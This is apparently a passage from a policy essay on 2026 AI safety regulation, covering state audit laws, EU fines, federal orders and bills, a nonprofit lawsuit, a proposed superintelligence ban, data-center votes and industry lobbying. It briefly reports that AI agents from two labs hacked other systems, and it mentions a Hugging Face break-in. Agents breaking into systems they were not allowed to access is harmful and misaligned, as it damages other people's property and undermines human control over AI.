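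In Illinois, a company must publish a redacted copy of its audit, which gives outsiders more information than the other two states do. But the company hires the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. A lab with weak thresholds could also still pass the audit.

The European powers are much stronger. A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €600 million for, among other things, giving the Commission misleading information. On December 4, Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers such testing.

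Two proposals would add to the state laws. A second RAISE Act in New York would require audits by state-licensed auditors (StateScoop, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). Washenko reported in December that a California bill, the Assure Act, would place outside auditors in the major AI companies (*California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026).

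### The federal government

No federal law requires labs to report on safety. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order threatening to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. Dunne credits it with narrowing laws in several states, including Colorado and Texas, but it did not stop California, New York or Illinois.

A second order, in June 2026, asked companies to show the government powerful models before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August, but it was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) complained in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. There are also doubts about the independence of the federal testing center, whose staff have been reporting informally to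 a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Passing the test may make a lab safer, but the public has little reason to be reassured while the standard is unpublished.

A Republican and a Democrat in the House circulated a draft Great American AI Act in June. Under the draft, licensed organizations would audit the leading labs twice a year, and state laws on AI development would be blocked for three years. House Democrats objected within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. That makes some federal standard more likely, but it's still unclear whether it would replace the state laws.

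### Whether distrust caused these laws

The record in California suggests that experts influenced the law more than public distrust did. Newsom convened a working group of academics, and in July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow its advice, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that because AI changes too fast for detailed rules, the law leaves companies to design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check. The experts were not wholly separate from the labs, since Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write both the working group's report and *Trust but Verify*, now works at Anthropic.

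The legislature declared in the law that public trust in AI "would significantly benefit" from access to more information, and that some developers' voluntary reports were not consistent or sufficient. Lawmakers therefore treated distrust as a problem that disclosure might solve. They didn't mention the companies' owners or profits in their findings.

Timing also counts against distrust as the main cause. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It* includes an August 2023 poll in which 82 percent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. A year later Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's stronger bill. Distrust was already high when that bill failed, so it can't explain why the next one succeeded. The expert report and the milder terms are better explanations, though distrust may have made it easier for legislators to vote yes. In Europe,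 the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT or the fortunes that followed, though negotiators added the rules on general-purpose models later.

Federal action on state AI laws has only sometimes matched public opinion. In a May 2025 poll that Public Citizen cites, nearly three in five likely voters opposed a ban on such laws, and two months later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban. In November, voters opposed another attempt at a ban by 57 percent to 19, but Trump signed his order against state laws the next month.

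The demand for regulation also extends well beyond people who expect the worst from AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65 percent of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate it. The share was 83 percent among those who expected AI's effects to be very negative and 43 percent among those who expected them to be very positive.

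### The lawsuit against five companies

The suit that Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed on November 12, 2026 is more clearly connected to disbelief, because the plaintiffs reject the companies' assurances outright. Relying on California's unfair competition law, the groups argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's use of their property, such as computer systems. To show that they were harmed themselves, they say they had to divert money and staff from other work.

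Swenson lists warnings from company leaders. Dario Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and Elon Musk warned in 2023 of "civilization destruction". Plaintiffs can generally use a company's own statements against it in court, but a broad forecast about AI doesn't establish that a particular model is dangerous or that developing it is unlawful. The court has not yet ruled.

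The suit could also discourage candor. If plaintiffs can quote any warning an executive gives but cannot sue over silence, cautious lawyers will tell executives to stop giving warnings, and the public will lose the statements it has most reason to believe.

### The superintelligence ban and the Manchester Compact

A ban would make most safety claims irrelevant, since no assurance from a lab would make a forbidden system legal. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a federal department for AI. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover existing systems. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since prioritized a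 narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on November 30. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes it as an agreement among nations on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will promote it during its 2027 G20 presidency. Burnham's stated reason was that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which is a concern about the technology rather than its owners. The independent checks would still address part of the public's distrust if governments agree to them and carry them out.

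### The votes on data centers

The clearest public votes against the industry in 2026 were about data centers and had little to do with safety claims. On November 3, voters in ten states opposed data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

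Someone who believed everything in a system card could still have voted against a data center. Places that hold these votes also tend to have organized opposition already, so they don't represent the country. In the nationally representative Annenberg survey, 49 percent opposed new data centers in their area and 21 percent supported them, a clear margin but much smaller than the near sweep on the ballot.

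The anger may still lead indirectly to scrutiny of safety claims. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, notes that candidates in both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects the new Congress to question labs about how they test models before release. Voters angry about electricity bills may therefore have helped elect people who will examine system cards. But in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) observes that AI was rarely the headline issue, so it may not have decided many races.

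### Lobbying and political spending

The industry has responded to the prospect of regulation with political spending. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees, with more than $100 million, which is more than 100 times the maximum fine for a false statement under SB 53. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Public Citizen accuses AI companies of setting up "phony" coalitions to mislead advocates.

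Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed SB 53 and in February 2026 gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. This is some evidence that Anthropic wants outsiders to check its claims, though rules can also favor established firms, as many people suspect. Brockman and Anthropic's founders all have fortunes tied to AI, yet their money went to opposing campaigns, so wealth alone doesn't predict what an owner wants from the law.

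Within months of the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit outside evaluators. The Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that lab leaders also wanted a slowdown so that government regulation could catch up. Public pressure may have contributed to both, but the companies also had reason to fear another accident.

### Dismissed warnings and checkable claims

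Distrust can do harm if it leads people to treat true warnings as advertising. Suppose a lab warns that AI will soon enable a new kind of cyberattack. A hospital can protect itself for $6 million, and without protection it would lose $10 million if the danger is real, so protection is worth buying if the chance of danger exceeds 60 percent. In the earlier example, a listener who thought labs without dangerous technology would issue warnings 60 percent of the time put the chance of danger at 57 percent, so a hospital that shared this view would not buy protection. If labs without dangerous technology actually issue warnings only 20 percent of the time, the chance of danger is 80 percent, and the hospital's distrust costs it $2 million on average.

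The public as a whole shows little sign of having made this mistake. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Trump has resisted a slowdown because of competition with China, not because he thinks the labs' warnings are advertising.

Distrust can also do good if it leads to rules that let people check companies' claims. The new laws mostly give officials that ability. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that companies must report incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the public can't obtain the reports under the state's records law. California and Illinois also keep incident reports confidential. There are good security reasons for this, but it means people have to trust the government to read the reports carefully,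 and most Americans have little confidence in the government on AI.

Legal duties may also change what companies promise. WilmerHale advises AI companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to make sure these match what they tell Congress and state officials. A lab that follows this advice will make fewer empty promises, but it may also drop ambitious ones it hoped to keep.
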